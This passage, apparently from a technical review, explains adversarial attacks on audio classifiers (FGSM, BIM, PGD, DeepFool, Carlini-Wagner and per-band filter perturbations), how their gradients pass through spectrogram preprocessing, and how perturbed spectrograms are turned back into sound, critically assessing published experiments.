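
Most audio classifiers do read spectrograms, and there the gradient has to travel back through the preprocessing. Prinz and Flexer used torchaudio, PyTorch's audio package, for this, and Joshi and colleagues also built their whole pipeline in PyTorch. Write x_n for the n-th sample, X_{k,t} for the STFT value at frequency k in window t, and F_{k,b} for the weight of frequency k in mel band b. The preprocessing computes

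$$M_{b,t} = \sum_k F_{k,b}\,|X_{k,t}|^2, \qquad Z_{b,t} = \frac{\log(M_{b,t} + c) - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

where M is the energy in a mel band, Z is the value that the network reads, μ_b and σ_b are the band's mean and standard deviation, and c is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of these stages and adds up every route from a sample to the loss:

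$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n} = \sum_{t,b} \frac{\partial J}{\partial Z_{b,t}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_b} \cdot \frac{1}{M_{b,t}+c} \cdot \sum_k F_{k,b}\,\frac{\partial |X_{k,t}|^2}{\partial x_n}$$

The factors belong, from left to right, to the network, the normalisation, the logarithm, and the mel filters with the STFT. The last slope is

$$\frac{\partial |X_{k,t}|^2}{\partial x_n} = 2\,w_{n-tH}\,|X_{k,t}|\cos\left(\varphi_{k,t} + \frac{2\pi k (n-tH)}{N}\right)$$

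where w is the window's weight on the sample, H is the hop, N is the window length and φ is the phase. The classifier discards the phase, but the attack uses it, because the phase determines whether raising a particular sample strengthens or weakens that frequency.

For FGSM, the extra work of attacking the waveform instead of the spectrogram is one backward pass through the preprocessing. Koerich and colleagues write that attacks on waveforms take much more time because audio has so many dimensions, but that cannot be the reason for their own STFT spectrograms, which have slightly more cells than the waveform has samples. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also say that attacks on raw audio need a lot of computation, but they mean the search for the smallest possible perturbation, which FGSM doesn't attempt. They also found that, for the networks they trained on raw audio, multiplying an attacked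 waveform by a small random number restored the correct label.

### What the logarithm does to quiet sounds

The factor 1/(M + c) is large when a band is quiet. Suppose three bands each contain a single frequency with a weight of 1, and the magnitudes are 10, 1 and 0.01. Their energies are 100, 1 and 0.0001, so if c is negligible, the logarithm multiplies the slopes by 0.01, 1 and 10,000. The factor |X| in the STFT's slope partly cancels this, leaving 2/|X|, which is 0.2, 2 and 200. If the network is equally sensitive to all three bands, the quietest contributes 1,000 times as much to a sample's slope as the loudest.

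FGSM uses only the sign of each sample's slope. That slope is a sum over many spectrogram cells, and the largest terms determine its sign. Quiet cells with large terms can therefore determine the direction in which FGSM moves the sample.

The linear approximation is worst in these cells. Suppose the waveform step adds 0.1 to every magnitude. For the magnitude of 10, the slope predicts that the natural logarithm of the magnitude will rise by 0.01, and it does. For the magnitude of 0.01, the slope predicts a rise of 10, but the actual rise is 2.4. If the attack tries to lower that quiet cell by 0.1 instead, the STFT value passes through zero to −0.09, so the magnitude rises to 0.09, nine times its original value, instead of falling.

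This overshoot may help explain an unexpected result in Joshi and colleagues' experiments on speaker identification with 40 speakers. One network identified the speaker correctly in 90.0% of recordings at ε = 0.001 but in 93.4% at ε = 0.1, a step a hundred times larger. They did not test for overshoot, and the network had been trained on speech with added noise, which would also make it more robust to loud perturbations.

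Prinz and Flexer needed very large FGSM steps to fool their log-mel classifier. Fooling it on at least 150 of 200 clips required perturbations with an average SNR of −7.74 dB, which corresponds to noise with about 2.4 times the RMS of the clip. The most clips they fooled with any step size they tried was 179, at an average SNR of −24.83 dB, or noise with about 17 times the clip's RMS.

### Converting ε

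The table shows what one step does in each representation.

| Array that the attacker changes | ε | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear STFT magnitudes | 0.1 | Changes a magnitude of 10 by 1% and a magnitude of 1 by 10%; raises 0.01 by 1,000% or clips it to zero |
| Spectrogram in decibels | 1 | Multiplies every magnitude by 1.122 or 0.891 |
| Decibels divided by a standard deviation of 15 dB | 0.1 | 1.5 dB: multiplies by 1.19 or 0.84 |
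| 80 dB stored in 256 grey levels | 8/255 | 2.5 dB: multiplies by 1.33 or 0.75 |
| Waveform between −1 and 1, speech with an RMS of 0.05 | 0.004 | SNR of about 22 dB |

A step on linear magnitudes adds or subtracts a fixed amount, while a step on a logarithmic scale multiplies or divides the magnitude by a fixed factor. Converting one step size into the other depends on each cell's magnitude, so no single conversion factor works for the whole spectrogram. Converting a step size between a spectrogram and a waveform also depends on the phase and on how the windows overlap.

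Perturbation budgets (ε) have to be much smaller on waveforms than on images. Joshi and colleagues tested values from 0.0001 to 0.2 and describe 0.1 as very perceptible, because speech samples cluster around zero in a Laplacian distribution. If the RMS is 0.05, a perturbation of 0.1 is larger than about 94% of the samples in such a distribution, while a perturbation of 0.004 is larger than only about 11%. Their smallest budget, 0.0001, is about three times the smallest step that a 16-bit recording can store.

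The effect of a given ε also depends on the range of the waveform. Gong and Poellabauer scaled their audio to run from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. If this halves the waveform and shifts it up by 0.5, their ε of 0.02 equals 0.04 on the usual scale, and speech with an RMS of 0.05 would have an SNR of only 2 dB after a single step. If the shift were not removed, the computed SNR would be about 28 dB, because the constant 0.5 would count as signal.

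Peechara and Sahay (2025), in *REVERB-FL*, take the gradient at another point, the complex STFT. They store its real and imaginary parts as two channels and let FGSM change both to corrupt a classifier's training data. With ε = 0.1, each complex value moves by about 0.14. That turns the phase of a cell with a magnitude of 10 by less than one degree, but it replaces the magnitude and phase of a cell with a magnitude of 0.01. Peechara and Sahay clip each entry to keep the result a valid audio signal. Clipping keeps the entries in range but doesn't ensure that the grid is the STFT of any real sound, because overlapping windows share samples and their values have to agree.

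### Silence and invisible changes

In a linear-magnitude spectrogram, the method raises a silent cell from 0 to ε if the loss gradient there is positive, and clipping keeps the cell at 0 if the gradient is negative. A silent passage therefore fills with scattered tones of equal strength, and no other sound masks them.

On a logarithmic scale, the perturbation adds less energy to the silent parts of the clip, and most of the added energy goes where the clip is already loud. In the 80 dB picture, a black cell can rise by 2.5 dB, which leaves it 77.5 dB below the loudest cell.

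On a waveform, FGSM usually moves every sample by ε, including those in the pauses between words. If the speech has an RMS of 0.05 and the room noise in a pause has an RMS of 0.0005, an ε of 0.004 gives an SNR of 22 dB over the speech and −18 dB in the pause. In the pause, the listener hears a hiss with eight times the RMS of the room noise.

Exact digital silence is an exception. If every sample in a window is zero, |X| and the STFT's slope are also zero, so FGSM does not change a sample whose windows are all silent. This effect does not occur in networks that take raw samples as input, because they have no STFT. Gong and Poellabauer padded short recordings with zeros, and FGSM may well have added noise to the padding.

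A change of eight grey levels is about 3% of the range from black to white, which is hard to see in a speckled spectrogram image, but it raises a cell's magnitude by 33% or lowers it by 25%. If the attack raises half of the cells and lowers the other half, regardless of how loud they are, the perturbation's RMS is about 30% of the spectrogram's, or 10.6 dB below it. Rebuilding the waveform changes that figure somewhat, because the overlapping windows average out part of the perturbation.

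A picture of linear magnitudes can mislead even more, because one grey level is 1/255 of the loudest magnitude, or 48 dB below it. A cell 70 dB below the loudest one rounds to black, and raising it by one level makes it 22 dB louder than it was originally.

Koerich and colleagues could not see any difference between their original and attacked spectrograms. But when they turned the attacked STFT spectrograms back into sound using the original phase, their listeners could hear the perturbation. The average SNR was 14.62 dB, so the perturbation's RMS was about 19% of the clip's.

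## Turning a perturbed spectrogram back into sound

An attacker who perturbs a spectrogram rather than a waveform needs to find a waveform that produces the perturbed spectrogram before they can attack a system that takes recordings. Usually no waveform produces it exactly, so the attacker has to use one whose spectrogram is close to it.

### Why no waveform may fit

Neighbouring STFT windows share samples, so an attacker who changes one column of the grid without changing the next can create a grid that no waveform would produce. AudioLabs' *Signal Reconstruction*, a teaching notebook by Meinard Müller, demonstrates this on a 64-sample sine wave with a spike in the middle. Three windows cover the signal, and each overlaps the next by half. Müller sets the middle column to zero, converts the grid back into a waveform, and computes the STFT of that waveform. The spike has disappeared, but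 the middle column is no longer zero, because every sample in the middle window also lies in one of the outer windows, whose columns restore part of the sound.

A grid is valid if it is the STFT of some waveform. In the genre classifier of Koerich and colleagues, the STFT magnitudes slightly outnumber the samples, so arbitrary changes to the magnitudes will almost always produce an invalid grid. This count doesn't measure how far away the nearest valid grid is. Halving the hop would double the number of magnitudes without adding samples, which would constrain the magnitudes more tightly.

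Even if the altered magnitudes are valid, the attacker still has to find a phase for every cell. A mel spectrogram also lacks detail. In the genre classifier, the attacker would have to recover 257 magnitudes per window from 64 band values, and many sets of magnitudes give the same 64 values. *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency* (Masuyama, Ueno and Ono, 2023) points out that the usual method chooses a set for each window separately. The chosen magnitudes may then not match any waveform, even if the mel spectrogram came from a real recording.

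### Reusing the original phase

The attacker usually has the clean clip, so the simplest remedy is to borrow its phase.

1. Compute the complex STFT of the clean clip and store the phase of every cell.
2. Perturb the magnitudes, and set any that fall below zero to zero.
3. Give each perturbed magnitude the phase that its cell had in the clean clip.
4. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to each column, which gives one short stretch of samples per window.
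5. Combine the overlapping stretches into one waveform by a weighted average.

If v_{t,m} is the m-th sample of the stretch from window t, the average in the last step is

$$x'_n = \frac{\sum_t w_{n-tH}\, v_{t,\,n-tH}}{\sum_t w_{n-tH}^2}$$

where w is the window's weight and H is the hop, as before. Griffin and Lim showed in 1984 that no other waveform has an STFT closer to the requested grid in squared error. With an unaltered grid, the procedure returns the original clip almost perfectly. Koerich and colleagues measured an SNR above 90 dB.

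Turning an altered grid back into sound loses part of the perturbation. The inverse transform is linear, so the rebuilt clip is the original plus the inverse transform of the perturbation. If the signs of neighbouring cells are unrelated, each cell keeps on average a fraction H/N of its intended change, where H is the hop length and N is the window length. For the genre classifier, this is 256/512, or half. A loud cell that the attacker raised by 0.1 ends up about 0.05 higher on average, plus or minus some spill from its neighbours. With windows that overlap by three quarters, a quarter of the change survives on average. FGSM's signs are not random, so the true fraction can be higher or lower. A perturbation that varies smoothly from window to window loses less.

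### Estimating the phase

When no phase is available, the standard tool is the Griffin–Lim algorithm, which relies on the same overlap that makes arbitrary grids invalid. According to Aalto University's textbook page *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a single magnitude contains no information about its phase, but many magnitudes together do, because neighbouring cells describe partly the same sound.

The algorithm gives every cell a random phase and then repeats two operations. *GLA-Grad++* (2025), which uses the algorithm to guide a speech synthesiser, writes them in essentially this form:

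$$Y' = A\,\frac{Y}{|Y|}, \qquad Y_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{STFT}\left(\mathrm{STFT}^{-1}(Y')\right)$$

A is the grid of magnitudes that the attacker wants, and Y is the current complex grid. The first operation keeps the phase of Y and replaces its magnitudes with A. The second converts the result to a waveform and back, which makes the grid valid but moves the magnitudes away from A. The output is the waveform from the last round. librosa runs 32 rounds by default, using a faster variant that carries momentum from one round to the next.

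The mismatch between the waveform's magnitudes and A never grows between rounds of the basic algorithm, but it can stop shrinking long before it reaches zero. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) reports that the algorithm often fails to recover a signal even when given the signal's true magnitudes and tried from several starting points. In Aalto University's example, it recovers a high-pitched sine wave decently but gets stuck on a low one, which completes less than one cycle per window. On real speech, the overall quality is good but the distortion is easy to hear. Magnitudes that didn't come from a recording are even harder, and *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) warns that extra rounds may never turn them into high-quality audio.

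To invert a mel spectrogram, librosa first fits non-negative magnitudes that match the given mel values as closely as possible, then estimates the phase with Griffin–Lim. Masuyama and colleagues tested this two-stage method on clean speech using PESQ, an automatic speech quality score where higher is better. After 500 iterations, it scored 3.31 with 80 mel bands and 3.82 with 160. Their own method, which estimates magnitudes and phase together, scored 3.68 and 4.06. Much of the damage therefore comes from the mel pooling and from choosing the magnitudes before the phase.

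Neural vocoders, networks trained to turn features into sound, are a newer option. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses one to attack speech-to-text systems. Speech that the vocoder rebuilt without the attack had a word error rate of 6.6%, close to that of the original recordings.

An attacker with the clean clip could also avoid most of this estimation by dividing each attacked mel value by the clean one and treating the ratio as a volume change for the frequencies in that band and window. Applying these changes to the clean STFT would keep the original phase and the detail within each band. Overlapping windows would still alter the result, but an unperturbed clip would not come back sounding poorly reconstructed.

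### Testing the rebuilt sound

Esmaeilpour and colleagues write that reconstruction "does not pose a technical difficulty", because there are many simple ways to convert a spectrogram to a waveform. An attacker can always get some waveform, but when the target system computes its own spectrogram from that waveform, it gets a different array from the one the attacker designed.

The attacker therefore has to run the rebuilt sound through the complete pipeline, starting from the samples, and count the attack as a success only if the label is still wrong. Neither the accuracy on the edited array nor a rebuilt spectrogram that looks right is enough to show that the rebuilt sound is misclassified.

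*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses this loss to defend speech-to-text systems. It converts each incoming recording to a mel spectrogram and back, transcribes both versions, and treats the recording as an attack if the transcripts differ too much. The conversion changes the transcript of an attacked recording far more than that of an ordinary one, and for some attacks it restored the original words. Those attacks perturbed waveforms. A perturbation designed on mel values may survive better, because mel inversion is designed to reproduce those values, but this has to be tested on the rebuilt sound.

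### Keeping each step valid

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) keeps the spectrogram valid during the attack. The attack isn't FGSM, because it takes up to 100 steps toward a chosen genre and follows the gradient instead of its sign. After each gradient step, it sets negative magnitudes to zero, attaches the original phase, converts the result to a waveform, and recomputes the magnitudes. The paper found one such pass per step sufficient. That makes sense because one pass already gives the spectrogram of an actual waveform, and more passes would only bring it closer to the intended magnitudes.

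The program then checks the SNR, which Kereliuk and colleagues define on the magnitudes, not the waveform. If the perturbation is too large, the program averages the new magnitudes with the original ones until the perturbation meets the limit. This can make the grid slightly invalid again, because the average of two valid grids need not be valid. The search stops when the network's average confidence in the chosen genre is high enough.

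The experiments used two collections with ten genres each: GTZAN and the Latin Music Database (LMD), from which they took the first 30 seconds of 3,229 tracks. Fully connected networks classified one 46-millisecond window at a time, while convolutional networks classified 100 windows at once, or about 2.35 seconds. For GTZAN, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) made the final decision from the hidden values of a fully connected network. The attacker knew nothing about the forest and attacked only the network underneath.

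| Classifier | Attacker's goal | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN, fully connected with forest | Random genre, 90% confidence | 49% | About chance (10%) | 23.0 dB |
| LMD, convolutional | Random genre, 90% confidence | 63% | 41% | 15.8 dB |
| LMD, convolutional | Random genre, 50% confidence, no real SNR limit | 63% | 28% | 11.2 dB |
| LMD, fully connected | Always wrong, 50% confidence, no real SNR limit | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
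| LMD, convolutional | Always wrong, 50% confidence, no real SNR limit | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |

When the attacker picks one of the ten genres at random, it is the correct genre a tenth of the time, so a perfect attack leaves 10% accuracy. In the last two rows, a perfect attack would leave 0%.

The fully connected LMD network was extremely fragile, failing on perturbations whose RMS was about 1.3% of the original's (a signal-to-noise ratio of 37.8 dB). The convolutional network needed perturbations of about 33% and still classified 21% of the tracks correctly. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the song altogether, so that 21% reflects failures of the search and doesn't measure the network's robustness.

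Kereliuk and colleagues also took ten recordings and tried to perturb each one so that the network would classify it as each genre in turn. They succeeded in all cases but one, with an average SNR of 26.8 dB when they required 90% confidence and 34.5 dB when they required only 50%. For example, the network classified the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" as disco with at least 90% confidence at an SNR of 25 dB. Without running a listening test, they judged the perturbations to be certainly perceptible but very minor, with pitch, rhythm and lyrics unchanged. In a Mozart finale that the network classified as reggae, the spectrum changed mostly at high frequencies.

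They used a single gradient step only to make training examples quickly. They write that such steps often confused the networks, but that the networks were usually not highly confident in their wrong answers.

The clean accuracy on GTZAN was 49% after Kereliuk and colleagues removed duplicates and distorted files and made sure that no artist appeared in both the training and test sets. With a random split of the clips, the same kind of system reached 81%. All 100 pop clips in GTZAN come from four artists, so a network can learn to recognise the artist, or the sound of the recordings, instead of the genre.

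### From attacked spectrograms to a waveform network

Koerich and colleagues shuffled the GTZAN clips at random, so their clean accuracies probably benefit from the same problem. They argue that this doesn't matter because they wanted to measure vulnerability, not accuracy. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but a network that relies on recording quality may be easier to fool than one that has learned something about the music.

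Researchers trained the same convolutional network design separately on STFT and mel spectrograms, and attacked both versions with FGSM and with BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. They then rebuilt sound from the attacked STFT spectrograms using the original phase, and fed it to a separate network that takes raw audio samples as input. Its first layer is a fixed bank of filters modelled on human hearing, followed by four trained convolutional layers.

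| Input | Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFT spectrogram | Spectrogram network | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Mel spectrogram | Spectrogram network | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Sound rebuilt from STFT | Waveform network | 77.99% (original audio) | 27.91% | 33.35% |

The accuracies are for whole tracks. The first two rows use a majority vote over segments, and the third uses the sum of the segments' class probabilities. The waveform network scored 78.29% on sound rebuilt from unattacked STFT spectrograms, so the reconstruction itself did not reduce accuracy.

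BIM did more damage to both spectrogram networks, but FGSM did more damage to the waveform network. The FGSM noise was also louder. The rebuilt sound had an average SNR of 14.62 dB after FGSM and 20.19 dB after BIM, so the FGSM noise had about 1.9 times the RMS. Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise at either SNR, so their results cannot show whether FGSM transferred better because it takes a single step or because its noise was louder. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same SNR and add a control in which random signs replace those of the gradient.

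Koerich and colleagues also never tested the spectrogram network on the rebuilt sound. The 17.35% is that network's accuracy on the edited array, so their results don't show how much of the attack against it survived the conversion. The waveform network's accuracy shows that the rebuilt sound can mislead a different classifier, which may be the more surprising result, but it was measured on five-second segments rebuilt separately, not on complete tracks that someone could play.

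BIM's average of 20.19 dB is just above the 20 dB threshold of audibility that Koerich and colleagues cite. However, listeners in their own test noticed differences in every pair, which gives that threshold little support.

For mel spectrograms, the reported SNRs are much higher: 42.69 dB for FGSM and 44.21 dB for BIM. Both figures compare the attacked sound with sound that Griffin–Lim rebuilt from the clean mel spectrogram, not with the original recording, so they leave out the error from the reconstruction itself. That clean reconstruction had an SNR of only 8.71 dB against the original. If the averages are taken at face value, the reconstruction error has an RMS of about 37% of the clip's, and the FGSM perturbation adds about 0.7%. The attacked clip would therefore have an SNR of roughly 8.7 dB against the original recording, about the same as without the attack.

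Waveform SNR is also a harsh measure of a Griffin–Lim reconstruction, because every phase error counts as noise. A clip with the sign of every sample flipped sounds the same but has an SNR of −6 dB. The 8.71 dB therefore doesn't show how bad the clip sounds, although Koerich and colleagues describe the clean reconstructions as very noisy. They themselves call the high SNRs misleading, and for the same reason did not test the waveform network on sound from mel spectrograms. An SNR of 42 dB could even mean that the reconstruction removed most of the perturbation, and the attack may then no longer work.

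### One gain per band

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) restrict the perturbation to multiplying each mel band by a single gain, held constant for the whole clip. This is more like the effect of a real microphone or room, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Every gain lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the mel values are magnitudes, a band can become about 0.8 dB louder or 0.9 dB quieter at ε = 0.1, and 3.5 dB louder or 6 dB quieter at ε = 0.5.

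Applying the same gains to every window avoids most of the conflict between overlapping windows. Multiplying the complex spectrum by fixed gains corresponds to filtering the waveform, so the attacker can apply a similar filter to the original recording and keep its phase. The match is approximate because neighbouring mel bands share frequencies. If one band's gain is 1.5 and the next one's is 0.5, no single filter can produce both ratios exactly for every sound. The correspondence also fails if the attacker multiplies logarithmic values, since filtering adds a constant to them.

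Their attack is a version of PGD. It starts with every gain at 1 and repeats

$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_j g_{ij}\right)\right)$$

where h_i is the gain of band i, g_{ij} is the slope of the loss for band i in window j, α is the step size, and clipping keeps the gain within its limits. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a gain is the sum of x_{ij}g_{ij}, where x_{ij} is the unattacked mel value. The printed rule leaves out x_{ij}, so a quiet moment counts as much as a loud one and some gains may move the wrong way. An attack with the exact gradient might do more damage. A single-step version would set each gain to 1 + ε or 1 − ε according to the sign of that sum.

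Dettmer and colleagues attacked PaSST, a transformer with 128 mel bands, and CNN14, a convolutional network with 64. They used ESC-50 (50 classes of environmental sound), SpeechCommands (35 spoken words) and NSynth (about 306,000 notes from musical instruments), and trained five models for each network and dataset. Accuracy fell substantially on all three datasets, even at small ε. The attacker controlled only 64 or 128 numbers per clip, whereas an unrestricted attack on the genre classifier's mel spectrogram can change 27,584 numbers.

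They also compared the attack with random gains from the same range, a control that Koerich and colleagues lacked. The gradient-based attack did significantly better in every combination except CNN14 on NSynth. At ε = 1 the attacker can silence the clip by setting every gain to zero, which should leave correct classification to luck. Neither method found this solution reliably, so the accuracies at large ε overstate how robust the networks are.

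O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) had already used gradient descent to tune a filter that changes over time and applied it to the audio itself, although Dettmer and colleagues believe they are the first to study such filter-based attacks. Dettmer and colleagues published sound examples and say the changes are hard to notice at small ε, but they did not test this with listeners. They report accuracies for filtered mel spectrograms, so they too leave open how often the networks would misclassify a recording passed through the corresponding filter.

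## Iterative attacks and why extra steps help

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean input, and uses its whole budget on a single step in the direction given by the gradient's signs. If the gradient changes along the way, some entries end up moving in the wrong direction. Iterative attacks take smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one.

### The Basic Iterative Method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM for images. It starts at the clean input, x₀ = x, and repeats

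$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size. The clipping brings every entry back to within ε of its clean value, and into the valid range if the array has one. Because the limit always refers to the clean input, extra steps never increase the budget. Targeting a chosen label works as it does for FGSM.

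In their basic iterative method (BIM), Kurakin and colleagues changed pixels by one grey level per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. A pixel needs eight steps in one direction to reach the limit, so ten steps leave room for one step in the wrong direction and one to undo it. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest ε, but raising ε as far as 32 hardly lowered it further. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM did when ε was below 48.

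### An example with two inputs

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, both 0 in the clean clip, and the budget is 1. Let the change in its loss be

$$L = x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

The slopes are 1 − 2x₂ for the first input and 0.4 − 2x₁ for the second. At the start they are 1 and 0.4, so FGSM moves both inputs up, to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 1.4, but it falls by 0.6, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in the right label.

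BIM with steps of 0.25 takes a different route:

| Step | Slopes before the step | New point | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.4 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, −0.6 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.025 |
| 4 | 1.5, −1.1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2, −1.6 | (1, −0.75) | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.5, −1.6 | (1, −1) | 2.6 |

After one step, the slope for x₂ has changed sign, so BIM reverses the direction in which it moves x₂. In steps 5 and 6, clipping holds x₁ at 1. The final value of L, 2.6, is the highest the budget allows. L is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so its maximum must lie at a corner of the allowed region, and the other three corners give −0.6, 1.4 and −3.4.

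A shorter single step would not have helped much. Moving both inputs up by t gives L = 1.4t − 2t², which peaks at 0.245 when t = 0.35. This kind of curvature could also explain why Prinz and Flexer found no FGSM step size that fooled their classifier on every clip.

The step size matters for BIM too. With α = 1, the attack goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both slopes are negative, then back to (0, 0), and repeats this forever. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, requires α to be smaller than ε. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) gives a step size of 1 for attacks on spectrograms with budgets from 0.0015 upwards. If both numbers are on the same scale, a single step would be many times larger than the smaller budgets. The paper also distinguishes between a version of BIM that stops as soon as the label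 changes and one that runs for a fixed number of steps. The first takes less computation, and the second usually produces a more confident error.

### Random starts and restarts

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard iterative attack. With a max-norm budget, PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips the total perturbation to stay within the budget.

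1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every entry of the clean input.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every entry by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If the attack uses restarts, begin again from step 1 with new random numbers, and keep the result with the highest loss.

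PGD differs from BIM in its random start. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection as a difference, since BIM clips instead, but under the max norm the two operations are the same because clipping each entry gives exactly the nearest allowed point. They differ under a Euclidean limit, where projection shortens the whole perturbation. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), which covers attacks on speaker recognition, describes BIM as max-norm PGD that starts at the clean input, and FGSM as BIM with one iteration.

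In the two-input example, the corner (−1, 1) is also a local maximum, with L = 1.4, so an attack that reaches it stays there. With very small steps, the attack ends there whenever x₂ starts more than 0.3 above x₁, which is true in about 36% of the square. A single random start can therefore do worse than starting at the clean input. With five random starts, there is about a 0.6% chance that all of them miss the better corner.

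The starting point seems to matter less in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many separate maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, so one run was about as good as another. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, as (−1, 1) does in the example. Larger perturbations resembled that gradient less. At small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to end up close to PGD's result.

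Restarts help more against networks trained to resist attacks, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). One such network, which Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, classified 95.6% of digits correctly under FGSM and 93.2% under one run of 40 steps. Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered its accuracy to 90.4%.

Villalba and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which attack had altered a recording. It identified 94.3% of successful FGSM attacks on speaker classification, but it labelled 10.9% of BIM recordings as max-norm PGD and 12.5% of max-norm PGD recordings as BIM. The network may have used the size of the changes to identify FGSM, which moves almost every sample by exactly ε, while repeated steps can leave many samples changed by less than ε.

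### Where the curvature comes from in audio

The problem in the example comes from the term −2x₁x₂, which makes the best direction for changing one input depend on the current value of the other. Audio classifiers contain several operations that create the same kind of dependence.

The energy in a frequency band is the square of a weighted sum of samples. Squaring multiplies the samples together, so the effect of changing one depends on the others. Moving two neighbouring samples in the same direction adds energy at low frequencies, while moving them in opposite directions adds energy at high frequencies. Taking the logarithm adds more curvature to the loss, especially in quiet spectrogram cells.

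Some kinds of normalisation can also add curvature. If the software divides each clip by its own largest absolute value, as it does for the networks of Subramanian and colleagues, changing one cell can rescale all the others. Subtracting an average and dividing by a fixed standard deviation add no curvature, because both operations are linear.

The network also multiplies together values that depend on the input. Long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, a common recurrent design, multiply their stored memory by "gates" that they recompute at every time step, so a long clip involves a long chain of products. Attention layers in a transformer multiply weights computed from the input by other values computed from the same input.

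An attacker who changes the normalised log-mel array bypasses the preprocessing and faces only the network's curvature. Extra steps should therefore help more on waveforms than on log-mel arrays, if the network is the same.

### The smallest perturbation that works

BIM and PGD try to do as much damage as possible within a fixed budget ε. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes each clip's label. One run of either attack can therefore estimate the classifier's accuracy at every ε, by counting the share of clips that it classifies correctly and for which the perturbation found is larger than ε.

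Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w · x + b, where the sign of the score decides the label. The shortest way to the boundary is perpendicular to it:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the score at the current point and moves to where the boundary would be if the score were linear. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Since the search can stop almost exactly on the boundary, the last step multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to every other class and moves toward the nearest. It therefore cannot target a chosen label, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes.

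DeepFool also has a max-norm version, which moves every entry by |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ in the direction that brings the score closer to zero. With two classes, this is an FGSM step whose length comes from the score. For the earlier linear classifier, with 27,584 weights of ±0.001 and a clean score of 0.7, the length is 0.7 / 27.584 ≈ 0.025, so the budget of 0.05 was about twice what the attacker needed.

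On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report an average perturbation of 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison exaggerates the difference. FGSM limits the max norm and does not minimize the Euclidean length. They also used one ε for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. They note that on some datasets FGSM left some images correctly classified even at a very large ε.

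Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Its Euclidean version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right)$$

where Z_i is the network's score for class i before the softmax, t is the chosen label, and c and κ are constants. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the score for t rises relative to its strongest rival, and stops falling once t leads by κ. Cross-entropy would go on rewarding higher confidence, which takes a larger perturbation. With κ = 0 the attack aims for a bare change of label, and a larger κ requires a safer margin.

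If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, finds a suitable value by binary search, which means running the whole minimisation several times. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the attack keeps inputs between 0 and 1 by writing x + δ = (tanh(v) + 1) / 2 and searching over v. A log-mel array must first be rescaled to that range. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues print an arctangent for the conversion back to v, but the correct function is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh(2x − 1).

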